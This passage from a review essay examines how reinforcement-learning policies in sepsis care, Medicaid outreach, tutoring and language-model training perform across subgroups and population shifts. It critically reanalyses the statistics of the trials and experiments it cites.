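It is harder to tell whether following those recommendations would help. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% interval 9% to 27%) when care matched the policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients and ran several checks for confounding. But clinicians gave vasopressin to only 31% of the external patients, so under the policy at least 56% would receive a drug that their doctors had withheld, perhaps sometimes for good reasons that nobody recorded.

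*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that randomised trials have found no clearly superior drug among the options after norepinephrine, while records suggest that the drugs' effects depend on severity. Trial averages could be hiding a real difference between subgroups, but the records could also be misleading if doctors choose different drugs for sicker patients.

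In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on 3,070 patients and applied it without retraining to 372 patients from another database. The new patients had more organ failure, with a median severity score of 9 instead of 6. Among them, the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.111 for the mildest cases, 0.117 for the middle group and 0.107 for the most severe.

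These nearly equal gains are not good evidence of robustness, because the evaluation gave clinicians higher values than the rewards allow. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. In the training database 61.4% of patients survived, so clinicians' average reward for these outcomes was about 0.23. The study also tested a version with small daily rewards, but these could add at most 1.05 over seven days, for an average of no more than 1.28. The evaluation gave clinicians a value of 1.84. In the new database, the limit is about 1.40 and the reported value was 1.71. An evaluation with errors this large cannot reliably detect a gain of about 0.11.

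Other transfer tests allow more adaptation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used the same language model to propose treatments at an independent site. However, the researchers refitted the parts that selected among its proposals and reduced the choices from 25 drug-and-fluid combinations to five doses of one drug type. The test therefore measures how well a hospital can adapt the system with its own data rather than how the original policy would perform unchanged.

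A policy that has learned to continue whatever doctors were already doing may give poor advice where doctors work differently. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two sepsis models on another database without retraining. One model's sensitivity to past treatments rose to 0.10, while the other's was 0.01.

### A health coach with seven users

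Many records can provide little evidence about subgroups if they come from only a few people. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied seven students who used a language-model health coach over several days. The coach could search the web, run code on health data or send emails and reminders. The students rated 280 of its 350 replies.

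The researchers used these logs to compare four hand-set policies, so they did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The two intervals overlap, and the first includes values close to no benefit.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers weighted the score. They gave more weight to successful tool use for people with high health literacy and to satisfaction for people with low literacy. Without those weights, never using a tool scored better on the objective measure of tool success and engagement (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly better on satisfaction.

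The next table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool compared with never using one. Confidence here means self-efficacy, or people's belief that they can achieve their goals.

| Health literacy | Confidence | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

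Users with low literacy and high confidence did worse on both measures. Ozolcer and Bae give no intervals for these differences, and with seven people in four subgroups, at least one subgroup had no more than one member. A tool's apparent effect in the logs may also partly reflect the kind of request that led the coach to use it.

The subgroup figures don't fit the overall ones either. The objective differences average out to the overall drop of 0.099 only if users with low literacy and high confidence account for at least 55% of the replies. Average satisfaction would then fall by at least 0.55, but the reported fall is 0.03. The weighting method can cause such mismatches because it does not preserve each subgroup's share of a small sample. The study shows how a favourable average could hide harm to a subgroup, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

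### Separate safety thresholds in a Medicaid programme

A policy can also treat groups differently on purpose. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, using records from a programme for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. All seven authors work at Waymark, the company that supplied the data. The programme's staff chose among nine actions, such as sending a text message, arranging a home visit or doing nothing. The reward was negative for an adverse event and zero otherwise.

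The method first estimates the risk of an adverse event in each recorded situation. It then sets a separate risk threshold for each group, so that about the same share of each group's situations counts as safe. Finally, it trains a policy to predict what staff did in those safe situations. The researchers repeated this with groups defined by age, sex, race, neighbourhood deprivation, use of health services, behavioural health and eligibility for a second public insurance programme.

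Basu and colleagues compared their method, which uses separate age thresholds, with three baselines: a single threshold for everyone, imitation of staff without any threshold, and imitation of staff using records reweighted to balance the groups. The first two comparisons were nearly exact ties, with estimated values of −0.165941 for both threshold methods and −0.165938 for plain imitation. A second estimator gave −0.157 for separate age thresholds and −0.158 for reweighting, with almost identical intervals of about −0.17 to −0.14. Basu and colleagues attribute the ties to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation model. The policies were also likely to be similar because they all learned by imitating the same staff.

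With separate thresholds by race, the share of situations counted as safe ranged only from 87.5% to 88.1% across groups, and the rate of adverse events in those situations ranged from 1.1% to 1.2%. The method equalises the share counted as safe by design, so the similar shares don't show that the groups benefited equally.

The estimated values differed by race, at −0.123 for Black members, −0.127 for White members, −0.156 for Asian members, −0.199 for Hispanic members and −0.206 for those in the "other" category. The paper describes the estimates as overlapping across groups, but the interval for "other" (−0.235 to −0.180) lies entirely below the one for White members (−0.151 to −0.107). The reweighted baseline had the same gaps, so the gaps probably reflect differences in health, circumstances or past care more than the choice between the two methods.

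If a group has fewer than 200 records for setting its own threshold, the method uses the overall threshold, because a separate one would be too unstable. The smallest groups therefore do not get the adjustment meant to protect them.

The researchers also evaluated conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that lowers its predictions for actions that are rare in the records. Its estimated value ranged from −4.3 to +4.2 across runs. No reward in this problem was above zero, so the positive estimates cannot be correct.

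### Reading ability and estimates of mathematical skill

Records are more reliable for measuring what happened than for estimating what would have happened under another policy. Researchers can use them to check which groups had the worst outcomes, how a policy's recommendations differ between populations, and whether its estimates of users are accurate.

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues checked the accuracy of such estimates in MATHia, a mathematics tutor used by more than 500,000 US students. Three of the researchers work at Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia and supplied the logs. The team fitted knowledge-tracing models, which ignored reading ability, to two years of data from 8,549 students in one school district. They used another model to estimate reading ability from students' first session and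 classified roughly the lowest quarter as "emerging readers".

The size of the average prediction error was about the same for both groups, but the errors tended to go in opposite directions.

| School year | Group | Correct first answers | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Emerging readers | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| 2021–22 | Other students | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| 2022–23 | Emerging readers | 67.3% | 67.9% |
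| 2022–23 | Other students | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The models slightly overestimated emerging readers, by 2.1 points in one year and 0.6 in the other, and underestimated everyone else. Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation had a similar problem when one model served both slow and fast learners. In MATHia, the overestimate would tend to end practice too early for emerging readers.

Results for individual skills varied more. By the main measure, the model was biased against emerging readers on 36 of the 50 most-used skills. For one skill involving exponents, it predicted mastery for them 26 percentage points less often than for other students. But this measure counts any lower prediction as bias, even when students do answer fewer questions correctly. A lower estimate also gives a student more practice, which may be what the student needs. The measure alone therefore cannot show which group the tutor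 underserves.

Reweighting the training data to balance the groups had almost no effect. Stinar and colleagues suggest treating reading as a separate skill in exercises that depend on it, so that the tutor could distinguish a student who struggles with exponents from one who struggles to understand the question. The logs are not enough to determine whether emerging readers moved on before they had learned the mathematics. That would require testing them again later.

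## Trials with real students

Past records don't show how the same students would have done under another policy. Randomised trials come closer to showing this, because researchers assign students to policies by chance and then give everyone the same test, so differences in motivation and background should largely cancel out. In the trials below, no learned tutor did clearly worse than a non-learned alternative, and in two of them the students who knew least at the start seemed to gain most. This looks like the opposite of the result in SimEdu, where a learned tutor failed many weak students.

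### A programming course in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor during a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lectures and chatbot, and had to solve each practice problem before moving on. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. The control group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other group. At the end of the course, students took a written exam without devices.

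Unlike a DQN, the Taipei tutor keeps an explicit model of each student and uses it to plan ahead. The model's main quantity is E, the number of serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), E becomes

E′ = c + (E − c) · exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here c is the lowest number of attempts the student will ever reach, and τ is the student's learning speed. E drops faster for quick learners and after harder problems.

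The tutor cannot observe any of these quantities. A language model reads the student's successive code submissions and counts those that make a meaningful change. The tutor has a list of plausible student profiles based on earlier records, and raises the probability of the profiles that best fit these counts. To choose the next problem, it simulates 50 possible ten-problem futures for each difficulty level and picks the level with the highest average reward. It repeats this process after every problem.

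A model trained on earlier students' data sets this policy's starting probabilities, but Chung and colleagues wrote the equation and the reward by hand, so the mix of students affects only the starting probabilities. The tutor earns a reward of 1 when a problem's difficulty suits the student's current skill, and 0.25 less for each level it is off. By their formulas, the fastest learner the model allows is ready for medium problems after one easy problem, and the slowest after five. A slow student can therefore earn the tutor as much reward as a fast one, so the tutor gains nothing by giving up on slow students.

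The researchers first tried the tutor on simulated versions of ten students from a pilot course. It earned 0.975 per problem with fast learners and 0.903 with slow ones. It gave slow learners problems nearly as hard as those it gave fast learners, with average difficulties of 2.68 and 2.76. A tutor with access to each student's true parameters would have given the slow learners easier problems, with an average difficulty of 2.27.

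The researchers also trained a PPO policy in the same simulator. With the original reward, it learned to always give everyone the hardest problems. After they added a penalty for starting with hard problems, the policy earned 0.904 with fast learners and 0.890 with slow ones. Even a reward that treats students equally doesn't ensure that training finds a policy that adapts to them.

### Who gained in Taipei

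Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than the control group (p < 0.05), or about 3.5 marks above the control average of about 32. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report the conversion was not a perfect estimate.

The results differed by experience and by type of school:

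| Students | Gain from adaptive order (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New to Python or beginners | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Some Python experience | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

The tutor's effect was statistically significant for beginners but not for experienced students, which is not enough to show that the two effects differ. An interaction test estimates that difference directly. It was 0.249 in favour of beginners (p = 0.066), with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.51, so beginners may have gained much more than experienced students or about the same. The evidence for a difference between types of school was weaker still (p = 0.328).

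If the estimates are right, the tutor narrowed a large gap between experienced students and beginners. Experienced students scored 0.41 standard deviations above otherwise similar beginners in the control group, compared with 0.17 in the adaptive group.

"Beginner" here means new to Python, not academically weak. The Hechinger Report points out that all the students had volunteered for the course, and that many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. It is unclear whether the tutor would help less motivated students who are already behind at school.

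The main analysis also leaves out 277 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Ninety-four did not take the exam, and some of them may have been among those who struggled most. Another 29 were flagged for cheating. The remaining 154 were final-year students, whose adaptive tutor started a month late, about halfway through their shortened course. Including them lowers the overall gain to 0.116, which is not significant at the 5% level. The excluded share was almost the same in both groups (26.7% and 26.2%), so the exclusions probably favoured neither.

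According to The Hechinger Report, students in the adaptive group also spent about three more minutes on each problem, so they practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the control group.

Both groups solved about the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues used a statistical analysis to attribute nearly all of the exam gain to the extra time and attempts. The tutor may have worked mainly by giving students harder problems that took longer to solve, in which case a fixed order with harder problems might also have helped. The researchers' evidence against this explanation comes from only 28 students in the pilot.

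### Why subgroup tests need so many students

The Taipei trial was large for its kind, but still too small to determine whether beginners gained more than experienced students. The standard error was 0.067 for the overall effect and 0.135 for the difference between the two groups. It typically doubles like this when the groups are about the same size, because each group's effect is estimated from only half the students, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect would take about four times as many students.

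The trial's standard error was 0.135, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 0.38 or more. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.249, it would have needed about 1,600 students, or about 6,500 for a difference half that size.

The problem is worse for a small subgroup. If 5% of the students in a 770-student trial are hard to teach, each arm has about 19 of them, and the trial would probably miss any effect on them smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. It could show a convincing average gain even if the tutor did little for these students.

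Small tests also overestimate the effects they detect. In this example, an estimate must reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice that.

### A logic tutor with a rule and a learned policy

In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared a learned policy with a hand-written adaptive rule, which the Taipei trial did not include. They tested 113 university students practising logic proofs. The tutor could ask students to solve a problem themselves, complete a partly worked "guided" example, or find the mistakes in a "buggy" one. For the control group, it chose among the three at random.

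The second group's policy used knowledge tracing to estimate how well a student knew each rule of logic. It compared these estimates with the average scores of 721 past students at the same point, giving more weight to the rules needed for the current problem. Students who were mostly above average got a buggy example, and the others got a guided one. People wrote these conditions, so the policy is rule-based, but its thresholds came from data. The policy controlled only part of the teaching, because whether a student got an example or a problem to solve was still random.

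The third group's policy, a variant of DQN, chose among all three activities using 74 measurements of the student's work. The researchers trained it on records of 103 students from one semester. The reward multiplied test scores by a factor that shrank as students took longer.

The table gives average scores out of 100 on the final test. The researchers split students into low and high starters at the median score on an earlier test.

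| Students | Random choice | Knowledge-tracing rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.7 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Low starters | 60.4 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| High starters | 71.2 | 75.3 | 77.9 |

Among students who started low, the rule beat random choice by 9.4 points (p = .001) and the learned policy beat it by 4.8 (p = .08). Among students who started high, the learned policy beat random choice by 6.8 points (p = .008) and the rule beat it by 4.1 (p = .16). The rule therefore looks better for weaker students and the learned policy for stronger ones.

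The evidence for that pattern is thin. Tithi and colleagues report a direct comparison of the two adaptive policies only for the whole class, where they found no significant difference. The subgroups had 15 to 22 students per policy. There is also no clear evidence that either policy's advantage over random choice depended on where students started (interaction tests gave p = .18 for the rule and .59 for the learned policy).

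Even the significant results may be less certain than they look. Each student contributed six test scores, and the regression accounted for differences between problems but apparently not between students. Scores from the same student tend to be similar, so six scores from one student provide less evidence than one score from each of six students. If the correlation between a student's scores were 0.3, for example, the standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large. The rule's lead among low starters would still be significant (p near .03), but the learned policy's lead among high starters would not (p near .10).

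The learned policy chose guided examples 60% of the time and buggy ones only 4%, perhaps because buggy examples take effort and its reward penalised time. The rule chose 25% guided and 32% buggy examples, close to the mix that random choice would give. If the rule's advantage was real, it must have come largely from which students got each kind of example and when.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) also suggests that the choice of training data matters. It compared two learned policies in a classroom trial of a probability tutor. The first policy, trained on a small set of student demonstrations, let students choose how to work on each problem and intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. The second was trained with conservative Q-learning on a much larger set of past records. After adjustment for starting scores, students with the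 first policy did better on the final test than those with the second. They also did better than students whose tutor assigned the same expert-designed formats without adapting to them. Both comparisons used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

### A tutor moved to a different group of children

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023; published in *Machine Learning* in 2024) came closest to testing a learned tutor under a population shift. Children in grades 3 to 5 learned about volume through a story, with help from a software guide. When a child sent a message, the guide could respond with a hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a simple acknowledgment. The control group did the same mathematics task without the story, the guide or any hints.

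In the first study, the researchers used PPO to train the guide while children used it. The analysis covered 258 children with the guide and 68 without. Scores on an eight-point test rose by 0.84 points with the guide and 0.44 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.2). The policy was still changing when the study ended. Ruan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the mix of children shifted as they recruited from new sources.

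The researchers then trained a small network to imitate the guide's average behaviour and tested it, without further training, on new children. These children came from areas with lower household incomes and started with lower scores. Judging by the subgroup sizes in the paper, the share with a starting score of 0 to 2 rose from about 17% to 34%. This second study was small, with 17 children using the guide and 18 in the control group. Scores rose by 0.7 points with the guide and fell by 0.22 without it, but again the difference was not significant.

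The children with the lowest starting scores improved most. With the guide, they gained an average of 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second. In the second study, seven of these low scorers had the guide and five did not. Improvement differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.013), but not after the researchers corrected for comparing three levels of starting score in each of two studies. In the first study, 41 low scorers had the guide and about 14 did not, and the difference was not significant even before correction.

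The averages also imply that the other ten children who used the frozen guide scored about 0.4 points lower on the second test than on the first. With so few children, this drop could easily be chance. Children with unusually low or high scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if they have learned nothing. A control group helps distinguish this from an effect of the tutor, but five children are too few to do so reliably.

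Even a reliable result would not show that reinforcement learning caused the benefit, because the control group also lacked the story, the hints and any other support. Ruan and colleagues argue that the story alone is an unlikely cause, since an earlier study found no benefit from a story with standard hints. To isolate the effect of the learned policy, they would have needed a control group with the same story and hints but a simpler rule for choosing which hint to give.

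The policy did have two features that could protect weak students. Its inputs included each child's starting score, so it did not have to infer who was struggling. Its reward also depended mainly on test items that a child got wrong before the lesson and right afterwards. A child who started with one correct answer could gain as many as seven points, while one who started with seven could gain only one. Weak students could therefore have influenced training out of proportion to their number.

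### Where learning or personalising added little

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) compared a learned policy with a stronger baseline, a fixed schedule designed by experts. In a five-week trial, 56 children at a German primary school used a reading app that responded to their mistakes with feedback, a hint or the solution. One group's app followed the expert schedule, while the other's used a DQN variant that started from the records of 144 earlier children and continued to learn during the trial.

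On a scale that ranks children's reading from 0 to 100 against that of other children, the average rose from 38 to 53 with the learned policy and from 34 to 51 with the experts' schedule. The gains did not differ significantly (p = .49). The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference in gains from about 12 points in favour of the schedule to 6 in favour of the learned policy. The learned policy may therefore have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

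The policy had not settled by the end of the trial, and Riedmann and colleagues caution that this limits their conclusions. They observed that the policy showed struggling children the solution more often and gave stronger children more chances to try again. They did not test whether this helped either group, so the trial provides no evidence about harder subgroups.

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of whether personalising help is worthwhile at all. It used an online science platform that offers help after a wrong answer, such as a hint, an explanatory paragraph or definitions of key words. The researchers trained a bandit to find the best option for each question, using records in which the platform had chosen the help at random. Everyone who got that question wrong then received the same help.

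In a live test with more than 166,000 practice sessions, this policy beat random help in all six courses. In biology, students answered correctly on their second try 68.3% of the time, up from 58.5%, and the share of sessions that reached the practice target rose from 67.6% to 71.2%.

The researchers then used past records to test whether choosing help according to each student's ability, response times and other characteristics would do better still. Of about 7,500 forms of help, personalising significantly improved second tries for three, students' estimated ability for one, and the rate of completed sessions for none.

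This can happen even when help affects students differently. Suppose a hint raises weak students' chance of success by 30 percentage points and strong students' by 10. The best policy still gives the hint to everyone. Personalising the policy improves results only when the best action differs between students.

There was also less data for each comparison than "one million students" suggests, because the researchers had to test each form of help separately. For one question they describe, about 900 students received each form of help. If half of those students were weak and half strong, and about half succeeded, a comparison of two forms of help would reliably detect a difference in effect between weak and strong students only if it was at least about 13 percentage points. Schmucker and colleagues add that most of the questions tested recall, and that personalising might matter more for questions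 that need deeper understanding.

### How the designs compare

The five main studies differ in what they can say about robustness:

| Study | Alternative to the learned policy | Change of population | Students in subgroup tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Fixed order, easy to hard | Partial, with updated estimates | 710 in the interaction test for experience |
| Tithi and colleagues | Random choice, and a rule with thresholds from data | No deliberate change | 15 to 22 per policy and subgroup |
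| Ruan and colleagues | No story, hints or guide | Yes, in the second study | 7 and 5 in the key comparison |
| Riedmann and colleagues | Experts' fixed schedule | No deliberate change | No subgroup test |
| Schmucker and colleagues | Random help in the live test | No deliberate change | Often hundreds per form of help |

The Taipei trial involved a partial change in population because the 52 participants in its pilot were mostly university students. The tutor used their records for the first three modules, then switched to records from the high-school course. No group kept the pilot estimates throughout, so the trial cannot show how much the switch mattered.

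A learned policy can look much better or worse depending on what it is compared with. Riedmann and colleagues cite a review of 36 experiments on the order of teaching activities. In 21 of them, a reinforcement learning policy significantly beat every alternative tested, but in 71% of those, the alternatives were random choice or other learned policies. Beating random choice shows that a policy has learned something useful, but a sensible hand-written rule might do as well or better.

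### Why the trials need not contradict the simulations

A learned tutor can help weak students more than other students and still leave them with a large shortfall. In SimEdu, many more weak students passed with even the DQN that failed in the harder classes than with no tutoring, while strong students passed at the same rate either way. A trial with an untutored control group would have shown that this DQN helped weak students most, but its failure was visible only in comparison with the rule.

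Only Tithi and colleagues compared a learned policy with an adaptive rule and reported results for weaker students. Among students who started low, the rule led the policy by 4.7 points. The difference was in the same direction as in SimEdu, but the groups were too small to tell whether it was real.

Weaker students were also common in most of these trials. Beginners made up 53% of the Taipei students, and the logic trial split its class at the median. The theory predicts the most neglect when a hard subgroup is rare in training, but neither trial tested a tutor that was trained on few weak students and then used in a class with many.

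The rewards differed as well. The Taipei tutor earned reward by matching problems to each student's level, and the children's guide earned the most when children who started out weak improved. SimEdu's tutor was rewarded for free time, which gave it more incentive than either of these to neglect the students who needed the most help.

The Taipei results allow a rough prediction for a different class. If the subgroup effects stayed at 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and 0.008 for other students, the mixture formula would give an average gain of about 0.19 standard deviations in a class with 90% beginners and 0.03 in one with 10%. This prediction applies only to beginners like the motivated volunteers in the trial, not to students who are further behind.

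## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Experiments with language models can come closer than the classroom trials to testing a policy trained on few hard cases, because researchers can control how often hard cases, or successful responses to them, appear during training.

A language model is a decision policy whose state is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and whose action is the reply. Its population is the mix of users and the tasks they bring. A subgroup can be a kind of user, such as speakers of a particular dialect, or a kind of task, such as hard geometry problems.

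### Learning from ratings and checked answers

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then usually train it to imitate example replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people who compare pairs of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ for prompt x with probability

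P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward model's score and σ turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns to earn high scores, minus a penalty with weight β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the same comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a single reward model gives each group of raters influence in proportion to its share of the data. In an invented example, 80% of raters prefer short replies and 20% prefer long ones. The reward model learns to score short replies ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than long ones. If the language model was equally likely to give either before training and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives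 short replies about a million times as often as long ones.

In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, so raters' tastes no longer matter. Some problems are still much harder than others.

### Learning to try another tool

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game with a hidden hard subgroup. The player has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. On the 5% of chests that are hard, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key produces the same message on both kinds of chest.

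After the key fails once, the probability that the chest needs the hammer rises from 5% to 21%, and after a second failure it reaches 57%. Switching to the hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice before switching.

The researchers generated 9 million example games and trained small language models on them from scratch, so they knew exactly how often a switch appeared in each model's training data. They then applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train on checked answers. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is +0.75 and the others' is −0.25, so training makes the successful actions more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Razin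 and colleagues analysed this missing signal.

A group that only tries the key always fails on a chest that needs the hammer. The key usually works on normal chests, so training keeps reinforcing it.

When the example games often showed the switch, reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions in both directions. After two failures, the probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when switching is premature, it fell from 22% to 10%. The result was very different when the researchers made the switch rare:

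| How often the example games showed a switch after two failures | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 23 decisions | 21 of 30 |
| About 1 in 115 | 10 of 30 |
| 1 in 232 or fewer | 0 of 90 |

In the last row, reinforcement learning made the results worse. It reduced the small probability that the models had assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

A model that never switches fails on every chest that needs the hammer, but when such chests make up 5% of the total, this lowers average success by at most 5 percentage points. If they made up 75%, the model would fail at least three quarters of the time. This shift was not tested, but the failure rate follows from the mixture formula.

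The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Reinforcement learning sometimes improved decisions even on rules that had appeared in only 900 of the 9 million games, because the models had seen many examples of switching tools on other obstacles and could apply the same skill. Of the 210 runs in the rarity experiment, 53 learned to switch on all nine rules and 138 on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A small subgroup can therefore benefit from a model's successes with other groups, but only if it needs a skill that they also need.

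Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed. If one attempt has probability q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Summing this over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 35, and a 10% chance when it was 10.

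Extra attempts at the same problem helped much less than extra groups. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the most common switch when the attempts were in groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, about 20 of which needed the alternative tool, so a run could expect at most about 20 successful groups.

Models could also learn a rare switch with more training. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 in 232 decisions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues caution that the threshold of 35 is specific to their game and training setup. Their largest model had 85 million parameters, and they could not repeat the experiment on a model with 7 billion because it did not play whole games reliably.

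### Two behaviours in one model

Reinforcement learning can also damage performance on a subgroup that is missing from training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, showed this with a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and multiple-choice questions. They labeled each question A or B without regard to its content.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two behaviours. As "Alice", it answered A questions and refused B questions, and as "Bob", it did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model used each behaviour about half the time.

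They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed but had stopped behaving as Bob. Training on B instead had the reverse effect.

By the mixture formula, training on A raises average accuracy only if A questions make up nearly two thirds or more of the questions in later use. Most of the improvement on A restored accuracy the model had lost when the researchers built in the two behaviours, before which it had scored 65%.

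A simple model explains the change. Suppose a policy uses fixed behaviour i with probability w_i, and that behaviour earns an average training reward of r_i. Reinforcement learning raises the score that determines w_i at a rate of

w_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Behaviours that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when two behaviours tie for best, the one that was more common at the start pulls further ahead.

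A third, more robust behaviour that answered both kinds of question would earn exactly as much reward as Alice's in training on A alone, so training would not favour it. Adding even a few B questions would make it earn more than Alice's. No such behaviour was available in the actual experiment, so a few B questions would not have been enough for another behaviour to earn more than Alice's.

The researchers found the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and in a version with 20 behaviours. But in every case they had deliberately taught the model to refuse some questions or answer them wrongly. They describe the results as an existence proof, meaning that the experiments show that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

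### Differences between groups of users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the language models it tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had real people ask a shopping assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to do things such as return an order. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, the latter based on only 22 participants.

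If these rates held for other mixes of the two groups, average success would be 49.5% with 10% African American English speakers and 42.2% with 75%. Differences between the groups other than dialect may explain some of the gap. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

Another approach varies the writing while keeping the request roughly the same. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese prompts into English of varying fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. They scored several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect came with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size came with a gain of about 0.21.

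Part of this difference may come from the requests. One aspect of fluency was how well the writer developed the ideas, and the instructions for the lowest level of this aspect called for vague or insufficient content. Even a perfect model would struggle to answer a request that left out important details. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated with those of human judges at only 0.55.

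### Simulated users

Developers often test assistants on language models that simulate users, since this is much cheaper than recruiting people. When Seshadri and colleagues tested this practice on 115 shopping tasks, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user.

The comparison with real people used 18 tasks on which the assistant had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated users. With real users in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks that the assistant always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real users, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

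Some of the first error probably comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. This cannot explain why simulated users represented one group better than the other, because both groups did tasks from the same set. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American English. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore have missed that the assistant served the second group worse.

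### Separating reinforcement learning from pretraining

These comparisons test finished models, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the gaps. The gaps may instead come from pretraining data with little of a dialect, for example, or from fine-tuning examples in only one style.

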